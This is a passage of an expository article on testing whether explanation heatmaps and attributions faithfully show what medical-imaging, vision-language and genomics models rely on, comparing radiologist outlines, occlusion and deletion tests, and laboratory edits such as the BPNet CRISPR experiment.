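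Heatmaps also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. The rank correlation between predicted probability and overlap was 0.29 across all findings, but 0.73 for pneumothorax and 0.69 for pleural effusion. Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction.

The overlap figures may exaggerate the link between the model's confidence and how accurately its heatmaps locate findings. For this analysis, heatmaps were blanked if their predicted probability fell below a cut-off, so an image that showed the finding but had a low probability could score zero automatically. The hit rates avoid this problem, and they show higher confidence going with better location for only four of the ten findings.

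### Later uses of the outlines

The 2022 scores come from explanation methods and networks that were already several years old, but researchers still use the outlines. Gosai and colleagues used them to test whether language models could locate a finding when told it was present. Over nine findings, the newly released GPT-5 averaged 49.7%, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma, a smaller medical model, 17.7%. Grad-CAM had averaged 59.9% and the radiologists 80.1%. The outlines are the right reference for this test because the researchers asked the models for a location and an outline marks one.

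Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used 643 outlines from the smaller validation set to assess heatmaps for models that answer written questions about X-rays. At most 21.4% of a heatmap's total score fell inside the outline. The share was similar, 20.9%, for Grad-CAM on a conventional chest X-ray network, so it does not by itself distinguish the two kinds of model. Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the heatmaps with shuffled ones and hid patches of the X-rays to see which changed the answers.

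### The enlarged-heart objection

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) also used the outlines in *MedicalPatchNet*, but argued that they are a poor test of an explanation. For example, radiologists mark an enlarged heart by outlining the whole heart, but a network may need only the edge, since how far it extends shows how big the heart is. A heatmap of the edge would then correctly show what the network used but overlap little with the radiologists' outline.

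The invented grid illustrates this. If the outline represents an enlarged heart, the heatmap highlights its right-hand border, and the overlap at the higher cut-off is 0.25. The pointing game is easier to pass, because a brightest point just inside the border counts as a hit. But if E2 had been the brightest cell, the same sort of explanation would have counted as a miss.

The network that Wienholt and colleagues built supports their objection better than the example does. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each one separately, and averages the scores to make its prediction. This shows exactly how much each patch contributed, but not what the network responds to within a patch. MedicalPatchNet was about as accurate as a standard network on the ten findings (average AUC 0.907 against 0.908). Yet the brightest point of its map was inside the radiologists' outline only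 48.5% of the time, and only 26.9% of the time for enlarged hearts. A version that weights the map by the predicted probability reached 46.4% for hearts. An explanation can therefore give each patch's exact contribution to the prediction and still miss the radiologists' outline more than half the time.

Scoring heatmaps against the outlines can also favor an unfaithful method. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures from the letter marking the patient's side, because every fracture in its training data came with an "R". A method that correctly highlights the letter never overlaps a fracture, while one that highlights bones at random sometimes does, so the random method scores better.

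Similarly, in one real image, the networks diagnosed a pneumothorax that was not there, and the maps from all four explanation methods highlighted a chest tube. Doctors treat pneumothorax with chest tubes, so a network can easily learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. The heatmaps were useful because their wrong location revealed a likely reason for the false diagnosis.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their scores could not separate faults in the network from faults in the explanation method. They worried most that people would reject a good network because of a bad heatmap.

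### When a clinician reads the heatmap as a location

The objection concerns what a heatmap shows about the model, but many clinicians will want to use it to find abnormalities. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes a chest X-ray system in Thailand, presents heatmaps as showing where an abnormality lies, so that radiologists can verify it faster. Low overlap is a defect for this purpose, because a heatmap that directs a radiologist to the wrong part of the lung can waste time or lead to a missed nodule, even if it faithfully shows what the network used.

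Which score matters depends on the task. In the Thai study, an average of only 13% of the highlighted area lay on the nodule, but the system located 83% of nodules by the study's own count. The researchers regard the 13% figure as an expected result of drawing large highlights over small targets. Their view is reasonable if the heatmap only has to direct a radiologist to the right area, but such low overlap would be a serious fault if someone used the heatmap to measure the nodule or plan a biopsy.

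Experts can also grade the heatmap's location directly. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), they judged 54.3% of 116 heatmaps clinically acceptable and gave 26.7% the lowest grade, mostly because the heatmap highlighted pacemaker leads or other hardware. An acceptable location does not show that the prediction is correct. In a separate check of 100 cases, the system's urgency ratings barely agreed with a radiologist's (0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

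In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heatmaps from 1 to 5 and tended to give higher ratings to those with greater overlap (correlations of 0.46 and 0.43). Some correlation was to be expected, because the instructions told them to grade how well the highlights matched the relevant regions. The result does not show that better-placed heatmaps lead to better diagnoses. Saporta and colleagues wrote that the effect of heatmaps on doctors' trust and performance was "underexplored".

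Using the same heatmap to check a model and to locate disease is also risky. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a summary of the 2022 study, describes heatmaps as a way for doctors to see whether a model is focusing on the same areas as they do. That use is a check on the model, so the enlarged-heart objection applies in full. If the aim is to locate disease, developers can train a model on outlines. Gosai and colleagues point out that regulators already treat software that diagnoses and software that locates as separate categories.

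The outlines can support a claim about location, provided that it specifies the finding, the network and how well other radiologists match the outlines. With the DenseNet121 networks of 2022, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the outline for 90% of enlarged hearts, compared with 97% for other radiologists. The figure was 38% with the standard network that Wienholt and colleagues used for comparison, although the explanation method, finding and test images were the same.

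## When a heatmap does not show what the model used

A radiologist's outline marks where a disease is. To find out which parts of an X-ray a model relied on, researchers have to change the X-ray and see whether the model's answer changes. In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan used both radiologists' outlines and altered X-rays to study vision-language models, which take an image and a written question (for example, whether the heart is enlarged) and reply in words. Developers often display these models' attention weights as a heatmap, since the weights set how strongly a model draws on each patch of the image.

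Sadanandan and Behzadan tested three versions of MedGemma, two of which had extra training to make their answers depend less on how a question is worded. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, another radiology model, and Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose one. They counted a heatmap as faithful only if the model used the image at all and the heatmap concentrated on regions that changed the answer when hidden.

### Moving the radiologists' boxes

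Radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings in 637 X-rays from the PadChest collection. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much of each box the attention covered. That figure means little on its own, because attention spread evenly over the whole picture would cover part of any box. They therefore repeated the measurement with misplaced boxes as negative controls. A heatmap that locates the finding should score clearly higher on the true box than on the misplaced ones.

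| Box | Coverage by the base MedGemma's attention |
|---|---|
| True box | 0.037 |
| True box, shifted | 0.042 |
| Random box | 0.048 |
| Random box far from the finding | 0.052 |

The true box had the lowest score of the four, but its 95% interval, 0.031 to 0.044, includes the score of the shifted box. Attention was therefore probably unrelated to the finding's location, rather than systematically lower there. The other two versions of MedGemma gave the same pattern, as did other layers of the network.

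The results were better with the Stanford outlines, though still poor. No more than 22% of any heatmap fell inside the outlines, but MedGemma's attention beat a control with shuffled outlines by 4 to 7 percentage points. Attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers, barely beat the control. The brightest point in Qwen3-VL's heatmaps was never inside an outline.

### Hiding one patch at a time

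Neither comparison shows what the models used. For that, Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and covered the 256 patches with grey, one at a time. Let $m$ be the model's margin, which is how far its chosen answer leads the alternative. The importance of the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ is the drop in the margin when that patch is hidden:

$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patch hidden}}$$

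Suppose the model's score for "yes" is 2.0 higher than its score for "no". If hiding a patch at the base of the lung cuts that lead to 1.2, the patch has an importance of 0.8. If hiding a patch near the shoulder increases the lead to 2.3, that patch has an importance of −0.3 because it counted against "yes". A faithful heatmap should be bright where importance is high, so brightness and importance should have a clearly positive rank correlation across patches.

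| Model | Correlation of attention with patch importance | Share of importance inside the radiologists' box | Share of attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, lighter extra training | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, fuller extra training | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

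The negative correlations are small, and on a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's were slightly positive (about 0.05 to 0.06). Attention was close to unrelated to what mattered for the prediction, which is still a problem because clinicians might read it as an explanation.

MedGemma also relied on the areas inside the radiologists' boxes more than its heatmaps suggest. In all three versions, these areas held a larger share of the importance than of the attention. A radiologist who judged MedGemma by its attention would rate it too low, at least on this point.

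LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but it hardly used the X-ray. It gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so hiding a patch changed almost nothing. A rank correlation ignores the size of the changes, so it treats importances of 0.001 and 0.002 the same as 1 and 2. The positive correlation means that attention loosely followed the order of some tiny effects.

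Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried five other explanation methods on MedGemma, this time counting both increases and decreases in the margin as important. Attention rollout, attention multiplied by gradients, and Integrated Gradients had correlations with the occlusion results between −0.18 and −0.28, similar to attention itself. The other two had correlations near zero. Checking these methods against one another could not have corrected the explanation, since none of the six, including attention, matched the occlusion results.

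#### What the classifiers show

If every heatmap fails a test, the test may be faulty. To check for this, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two conventional chest X-ray classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. The heatmaps from both classifiers scored better than the shuffled-outline baseline on every measure of location, so the outlines and scoring can detect a well-placed heatmap.

The classifier results do not show that conventional models have much better heatmaps. One classifier had a pointing-game hit rate of 37.5%, 12.5 points higher than with shuffled outlines. In one version of MedGemma, attention multiplied by gradients had a hit rate of 39.7%, 17.1 points higher than its control.

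Most of the argument depends on the comparison with patch importance, which also did not include the classifiers. Their heatmaps were tested for faithfulness with a different method, insertion, which starts from a blank image and restores patches from the brightest in the heatmap to the dimmest. If the heatmap is faithful, the model's confidence should recover quickly. DenseNet121 scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. The gain of 0.024 was statistically clear but no larger than the upper limit reported for the vision-language models. A stronger control would be to run the same patch-by-patch test on a model whose attributions are known to be right.

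### Better-placed heatmaps for brain tumours

If heatmaps miss the disease, developers can try to improve them by changing how the model is trained. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested one such change on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. The network had to classify each tumour as a meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour.

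The change added a penalty based on Grad-CAM. If a scan is flipped, its heatmap should flip with it, and the result should resemble that scan's own heatmap more than those of other scans. Training did not use the tumour outlines. Akter and colleagues put all of each patient's scans in either the training data or the test data.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
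| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |
| Pointing-game hits | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Share of heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Deletion, the reverse of insertion, starts by removing the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's confidence should collapse early. Region removal does the same with 70 larger pieces of the image, but its scoring scale is reversed.

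The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but some faithfulness scores improved, some worsened and others stayed the same. The pattern differed for meningioma alone, where insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41. Much of this may be noise, since the overall scores typically varied by 0.04 to 0.07 between the five splits of the data, and Akter and colleagues used only one random seed. They rightly conclude only that better overlap with the tumour is not evidence that the heatmap explains the network better.

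#### Naming the tumour without seeing it

High accuracy on this dataset is especially weak evidence that a classifier uses the tumour. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) obtained high accuracy with no information about the tumour itself. They propose that this was possible because radiologists built their own knowledge into the data when they chose which slices through the head to include from each MRI examination. A pituitary tumour, for example, grows at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one also shows the anatomy around it. A network can learn to recognise that part of the head instead of the tumour.

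Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect with 44 trained networks. With the tumour masked out, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the three tumour types) was still between about 0.80 and 0.93. With only the tumour visible, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.48, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

Those figures probably overstate how little the networks use the tumour. As Li and Oluwadare point out, a tumour alone on a blank background looks nothing like the training scans. A scan with the tumour cut out may also still reveal the tumour's position and size, because the hole has its shape. But the high scores without the tumour are hard to dismiss, because the blank area should have made the task harder.

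The scores for pituitary tumours seem at first to fit this account. With ordinary training, the network was 94.87% accurate, but Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the tumour only 7.13% of the time. The same heatmaps had excellent scores for deletion (0.07) and region removal (0.91), so they seem to show what the network used, which was mostly outside the tumour.

### The trouble with blanked-out images

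The pituitary scores could also arise if the network rarely predicts "pituitary" when any large part of a scan is missing. Its confidence would then collapse early whichever pixels were removed first, so the deletion and region-removal scores would be excellent. The insertion score would be poor because confidence would stay low until most of the scan was restored, and it was in fact poor, at 0.43. Removing pixels in random order would help to separate the two explanations. If random removal also scored near 0.07, the deletion score could not be used to judge the heatmap.

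Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give an example of this kind of distortion, called missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An occlusion test would have marked those irrelevant parts as important to the diagnosis.

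Missingness bias also complicates the comparison of Akter's two networks. Insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05 with the new training. A network that stays more confident when images are damaged would score higher on both, even if the faithfulness of its heatmaps had not changed. Comparing the two networks therefore requires a random-order control for each.

#### The fill

Researchers can hide a region with black, grey, a blur or invented but realistic tissue, and the choice can change the result. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a deletion test on maps of defects in silicon wafers. One type of network ranked in the middle when zeros replaced the deleted regions and at the bottom when a blur did. Zero suits a wafer map because it already means "background" there, whereas a flat grey square is never natural in an X-ray.

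Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills in their patch test, and none made the correlations positive. They also ran a better-controlled version of the test on another model, CheXagent, comparing hiding the radiologists' box with hiding a random region of the same size. Both regions get the same unnatural fill, so much of the distortion should cancel out. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the true box reduced the margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random region, and by 0.692 more when they used a blur. On PadChest the difference was only 0.038, which could easily be due to chance. CheXagent therefore relied on the marked region in the VinDr-CXR X-rays, but perhaps not in those from PadChest.

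#### The size of the patch

Suppose fluid around a lung covers four patches, and the model answers "yes" if any one of them is visible. Hiding a single patch changes nothing, so all four get an importance of zero, even though hiding them together would reverse the answer. Larger patches reduce this problem but show the location of a small nodule less precisely. Limited memory restricted Sadanandan and Behzadan to an 8-by-8 grid for Qwen3-VL, so each of its patches was four times as large as MedGemma's, and the two models' correlations are not strictly comparable.

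In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to remove the finding inside the radiologists' box while keeping the X-ray realistic. They included only cases in which this edit reversed a correct answer and a control edit to the rest of the image left the answer unchanged. This gave 3,940 cases across six models in which the answer demonstrably depended on what was inside the box.

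None of the 11 explanation methods tested found the box reliably. One covered it almost every time, but only by highlighting nearly the whole image. Another, an occlusion method, covered 41% of the box on average, and 45% of the area it highlighted was inside the box. The poor match is partly due to how loosely a box can fit the evidence, since a model may need only the edge of a heart. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat an occlusion map as the true record of what a model used, which is roughly how it is used in the July audit.

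For one general-purpose model, only 2.3% of the questions remained after filtering, so the result describes a small and unusually clear set of cases.

#### Ways around the problem

Sridhar and colleagues propose a small correction to the model's outputs that takes little compute and makes its predictions on images with parts hidden match its predictions on the originals. It reduced missingness bias in tests on scans, text and tables. But the correction is trained to restore the original prediction even when the hidden part was the real evidence for it, so it could also conceal some of the dependence that an occlusion test is meant to find.

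A vision transformer handles an image as a set of separate patches, so software can drop some of them before the calculation starts. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that a convolutional network, by contrast, has to process every part of the image, including the blank ones. After partial masking, such networks misclassified a panda as a soccer ball and a corgi as a doormat.

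### One breast MRI model, several rankings

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used this property to test how much the testing procedure matters. Their transformer classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They ran the same deletion test on the same heatmaps with four ways of removing a patch. One of them, attention masking, excludes the patch from the network's calculation. Lower scores are better.

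| Order of removal | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The "black" was far darker than anything in the real scans, and it seems to have disrupted the network so much that the order of removal hardly mattered. With attention masking, the best methods beat random order by 0.176. A test that cannot distinguish a real heatmap from a random one is useless for choosing between real ones, which is a good argument against black patches. The argument against using the scan's darkest value is weaker, because that value separated the best method from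 random order nearly as well as attention masking did.

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking changed with the fill. Gradient Attention Rollout came first with black, Grad-CAM came first with white and with the darkest value, and they tied under attention masking. These differences are at most 0.010, well within the margins of error, so one column of results is not enough to show that either method is better.

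Whether a heatmap explains one particular answer made a larger difference. Grad-CAM can do this for an answer such as "malignant", while plain attention gives the same map for every answer. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and last-layer attention 0.407, where lower is better. Poolpol and colleagues then removed Grad-CAM's advantage by averaging its maps over the three possible answers, and its score worsened to 0.475. A study that ranks both kinds of map together may mostly be measuring which methods were given a specific answer to explain.

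The result also depends on how much of the scan is removed. Over the first 30% of patches removed, Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117), although they tied over the whole test. The early score is more relevant to a doctor who looks only at the brightest spots.

The breast network was right only 57% of the time, so it is not suitable for clinical use. This does not invalidate the comparison, because a heatmap can faithfully show what an inaccurate network used, but the ranking may not hold for a more accurate one.

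### Why neither test can replace the other

In one malignant case, all of the answer-specific methods highlighted the lesion, and a radiologist would have had little reason to reject any of them. Yet across the test set, their deletion scores under attention masking ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. A radiologist cannot see that difference by looking at the heatmaps, because it depends on how the network responds when patches are masked.

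A faithfulness test has the opposite limitation, because it cannot show whether the model used the right evidence. If a brain-tumour network ignores the tumour and relies on the surrounding anatomy, a heatmap of that anatomy should get a high score. Only someone who knows where the tumour is can see that the network has learned the wrong thing.

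## Antibiotics and gene regulation: explanations tested in the laboratory

Biologists can test an explanation by changing the thing that a model's input describes. They can change two letters of the DNA in a living cell, or test two molecules that differ by a single ring of atoms. The tests on X-rays and brain scans changed only the model's input, since a radiologist cannot put a tumour into a healthy patient to see how a network's prediction changes.

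### Changing two parts and measuring both

Suppose a model reads a stretch of DNA and predicts how strongly it switches on a gene. For one stretch, the predicted and measured activity are both 100. An attribution gives site A a high score and site B a score near zero. Researchers scramble A in one copy of the DNA and B in another, run the model on both altered copies, and measure the activity of both in cells. For each of five possible outcomes, the table lists the activity after changing A, then the activity after changing B.

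| Predicted (A, B) | Measured (A, B) | Explanation | Model | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 100 | 30, 100 | Faithful | Right about both sites | Only A is needed |
| 30, 100 | 100, 100 | Faithful | Wrongly relies on A | Neither site is needed |
| 30, 100 | 30, 30 | Faithful | Misses B | Both sites are needed |
| 100, 30 | 100, 30 | Unfaithful | Right about both sites | Only B is needed |
| 100, 30 | 30, 100 | Unfaithful, but matches the experiment | Wrong about both sites | Only A is needed |

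An experimenter who changed only A, and never ran the model on the altered DNA, would see the activity fall to 30 in three of the five cases and would probably report a success each time. But in one of those cases scrambling B lowers the activity just as much, and in another the model doesn't use A, so the attribution was right by luck. Changing B requires a second experiment, but running the model on the altered DNA takes almost no extra work.

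Results from real DNA can be harder to interpret than those in the table. If the stretch contains a spare copy of A, scrambling one copy may leave the activity at 100 even though A is important. Scrambling a site can also create a new functional site by accident, so it is safer to try several replacements. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes DNA versions of the comprehensiveness test, which removes a feature, and the sufficiency test, which inserts it into random DNA. Researchers can run both in cells as well as on a model.

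### The search for new antibiotics

In December 2023, Wong and colleagues published *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* in *Nature*. They first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells. They then trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and used them to predict both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds, according to the review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*.

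To explain a high prediction, Wong and colleagues looked for a small part of the molecule, which they called a rationale, that the model would still score highly by itself. A molecule has too many possible parts to try them all, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of cuts, concentrating on the promising ones. Each cut removes a piece from the edge of the molecule, and the model scores what is left.

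In an invented example, a model predicts an activity of 0.80 for a molecule. Cutting off a side chain lowers the prediction to 0.76, and then cutting off an outer ring lowers it to 0.71. Removing one more ring lowers it to 0.05. The piece that scored 0.71 is the rationale. This is a sufficiency test, which checks whether the piece alone is enough to keep the model's prediction high. Fragments unlike the model's training data can distort the result, just as blanked-out patches distort tests on images.

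Wong and colleagues computed rationales for compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, and grouped compounds that shared a rationale into possible structural classes. They tested 283 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections. Active compounds were more common in the classes derived from rationales. Two compounds stood out, both from a class that worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

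These experiments were a strong test of the predictions, which could have failed on every compound, but they tested the explanations less directly. Grouping compounds by rationale concentrated the active ones, which is some evidence for the rationales because noise should not have had that effect. But molecules that share a rationale usually resemble each other in other parts of their structure too, so they may have similar effects even if another part is responsible. The model may also be more reliable for molecules in which it can find a rationale.

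A direct test would be to make two variants of an active compound, one with the rationale altered and one with an equally large change elsewhere. If the rationale is responsible for the activity, the first variant should lose it and the second should keep it. Chemists often make such variants when they develop a drug. The enrichment among the 283 compounds cannot replace this test, because it comes from comparing different molecules rather than altering one.

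Later reviews describe the result more strongly. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* concludes that the study "proved" that models in drug discovery can be interpretable. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, another 2026 review, contrasts it with the earlier discovery of halicin, an antibiotic found with a model whose predictions came without explanations. The review cites halicin's low structural similarity to known antibiotics (about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1) as evidence that it lacked a mechanistic explanation, but low similarity shows only that its structure was unusual. A rationale is also not a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't identify what the compound attacks inside the bacterium. It did help chemists narrow 12 million candidates to a few families, which is useful even if the rationale is only roughly right.

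### From attributions to DNA patterns

In the second case, which came earlier, researchers tested the explanation more directly. Proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each tends to recognise a short pattern of bases (the letters A, C, G and T) called a motif. A motif occurs by chance in many places where the protein never binds, so the surrounding DNA must also affect binding.

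Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, studied the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 in mouse stem cells. They used ChIP-nexus, an experiment that locates a bound protein to within a few bases, and found 147,974 regions where at least one of the four proteins was bound. Their neural network, BPNet, reads 1,000 bases of DNA and predicts how much of each protein's signal falls at every position. On chromosomes left out of training, it located peaks in the signal about as well as a repeat of the experiment did. It was much worse at predicting the total amount of binding in a region, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeat experiments.

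Avsec and colleagues turned the network's predictions into motifs in four steps:

1. The explanation method DeepLIFT scored each base by comparing the prediction with the one for a baseline of all zeros. They chose this baseline because its scores agreed best with the effect of changing single bases in the model.
2. A second program, TF-MoDISco, picked out short stretches with higher scores than those found in shuffled DNA. There were 145,748 of them.
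3. The program aligned similar stretches, grouped them, and averaged the scores in each group. This gave 51 patterns.
4. The researchers scanned all the regions for places that both resembled a pattern and had high scores.

Older programs find motifs by counting letters, which gives a different result from averaging scores. Eighteen of the 51 patterns were more than 40 bases long, and most of these came from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome. The copies are nearly identical, so counting letters makes every position look important. Averaging the scores highlighted only the few bases in each copy that helped to predict binding.

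#### How the patterns compared with earlier knowledge

Many of the patterns BPNet found were already known. One was the motif where Oct4 and Sox2 bind side by side. The bases BPNet scored highest in that motif were the ones that the proteins touch in a crystal structure of Sox2 with Oct1, a close relative of Oct4. Earlier studies had disagreed about Nanog's motif. BPNet found three versions, two of which contained a sequence that Nanog binds in another crystal structure.

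Avsec and colleagues did not find a combined Sox2–Nanog motif that earlier work had reported, and their binding data showed no sign that either protein used it. An expert grading the explanation against the published motif would have marked the omission as an error, although the new measurements supported the explanation.

In an earlier experiment, other researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded where the DNA became less accessible. Those places overlapped more with the sites BPNet scored highly than with sites from two standard motif programs. This supports BPNet's map of sites as a whole, but removing a protein affects the entire genome at once, so the experiment can't show what any one site does.

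#### Spacing rules

To learn how motifs work together, Avsec and colleagues put one motif into random DNA and recorded the predicted binding. They then added a second motif at different distances from the first. If predicted binding at the first motif rises from 10 to 15, for example, the second has increased it by a factor of 1.5.

Predicted Nanog binding rose when a Sox2 motif or another Nanog motif was nearby, most strongly within 35 bases. It also varied with the distance between the motifs, peaking about every 10.5 bases, which is roughly one turn of the DNA helix. The model therefore predicted stronger binding when the two motifs were on the same side of the molecule, although nobody had given it any information about the helix. Nanog motifs in the mouse genome showed the same spacing, and measured Nanog binding was higher at those distances. The model was trained on those binding measurements,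 however, so the agreement is not independent.

The rules were also one-sided. A Sox2 motif increased predicted Nanog binding, but a Nanog motif had no effect on predicted Sox2 binding. Since the two proteins are known to attach to each other, a biologist might have expected each to help the other bind to DNA.

### Editing the DNA

Avsec and colleagues tested this at one site on mouse chromosome 10, where a Sox2 motif and a Nanog motif are about 120 bases apart. They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases of the Sox2 motif in some cells and two bases of the Nanog motif in others. They grew three separate cell lines with each edit and measured the binding of both proteins.

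| Edited motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the edited motif | Almost lost near the edit, and reduced at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the edited motif, and reduced nearby |

All four results matched the predictions, but two were less informative because anyone who knew the motifs would expect a protein to stop binding at its own damaged motif. The evidence for the one-sided rule comes from the other two results, which measured how editing each protein's motif affected the other protein. These measurements could have shown that the rule was wrong at this site. If the proteins had depended on each other equally, editing the Nanog motif should have weakened Sox2 binding.

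The experiment did not test the most striking rule, the 10.5-base spacing, because both edits replaced bases without changing the distance between motifs. A test of the spacing would insert five bases between two neighbouring Nanog motifs, which would turn one of them to the opposite side of the helix. If the rule is right, binding should fall, and inserting about five more bases should largely restore it. Nanog binding fell around its edited motif, which shows that neighbouring sites depend on one another, but it does not show that they depend on the turn of the helix.

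Avsec and colleagues also chose the location because it had both motifs and clear periodic Nanog binding. They did not hold chromosome 10 back from training, so the training data probably included the unedited sequence. This would explain the model's good prediction for that sequence, but not its predictions for the edited sequences, which were new to it. The result is good evidence for the one-sided rule at one site and modest evidence that the rule holds across the genome.

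BPNet's method for finding motifs has since become routine. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of a standard motif database, includes patterns for 240 human proteins that its curators derived with BPNet, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. They kept only patterns supported by separate test-tube evidence of what each protein binds.

### Comparing scores with many measured mutations

Two edits at one site are too few to show how often an explanation is right. Laboratories can now measure the activity of thousands of altered sequences at once by attaching each to a reporter gene and measuring that gene's output. This gives a measured effect for each mutation. *BEND 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for DNA models, defines that effect as the change in an experimental measurement after an edit.

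In silico mutagenesis is the simplest attribution method to compare with the measured effects of single-base mutations, because it makes the same mutations in the model's input, one at a time, and records how the prediction changes. SHAP and DeepLIFT scores depend on a baseline, so they need not equal the measured effects even if the model is perfect and the scores are computed exactly.

Pooling data across sequences can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose every mutation in one sequence has a large effect and every mutation in another has a small one. A model could get a high correlation across both by predicting only which sequence is more sensitive, without identifying which bases matter within either. *BEND 2.0* avoids this by computing correlations within each gene or regulatory sequence and then averaging them.

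Early comparisons found moderate agreement. In 2019, *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* compared DeepLIFT scores with scores calculated directly from a reporter experiment, at about 328,000 motif matches. The correlation was 0.43, even though both sets of scores came from the same data.

Results are better for a single well-studied sequence. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* (2026) examined a stretch of bacterial DNA that switches genes on when phenol is present. The rank correlation between the effects estimated by the model and those found in experiments was 0.843 for 264 substitutions in the region where the activating protein binds, and 0.675 for 78 substitutions in the region where a DNA-bending protein binds.

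DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, also highlighted these two regions, but the researchers declined to call this a discovery because they had designed the sequences to vary mostly in those regions. A model cannot learn that a base matters if the base never changes in its training data, so a low score elsewhere may mean only that nobody had varied the DNA there.

Large general-purpose models do less well. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026) compared reporter measurements of genetic variants with predictions from models including Enformer and AlphaGenome. The predictions were only a modest guide to which variants had an effect, though they were better for strongly active sequences. This may partly reflect the experiment, which used isolated fragments of 270 bases, whereas the models were trained on DNA in its natural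 place on the chromosome, where distant sequences and DNA packaging also affect activity. The researchers warn that no single measurement is a complete standard for judging a variant's effects.

#### When the measurement shares the fault

An edit can even confirm a wrong explanation. DNase I, an enzyme used to find active DNA, cuts wherever the DNA is accessible, but it also cuts some sequences more readily than others. In *ChromBPNet* (2025), attributions from an uncorrected model highlighted the sequences that the enzyme cuts most readily. After the researchers separated out this bias, the attributions at the same site highlighted the motifs of two transcription factors.

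The uncorrected attributions were probably faithful to the model, since it had to predict the enzyme's cuts, and the enzyme's preference for certain sequences affects them. If a laboratory edited a highlighted base and measured again with DNase I, the signal would probably change as predicted, because the enzyme would cut the edited sequence differently. The explanation would seem correct even if the base had no effect on the gene. A different measurement, such as the gene's activity, would reveal the mistake.

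#### When the model never needed the site

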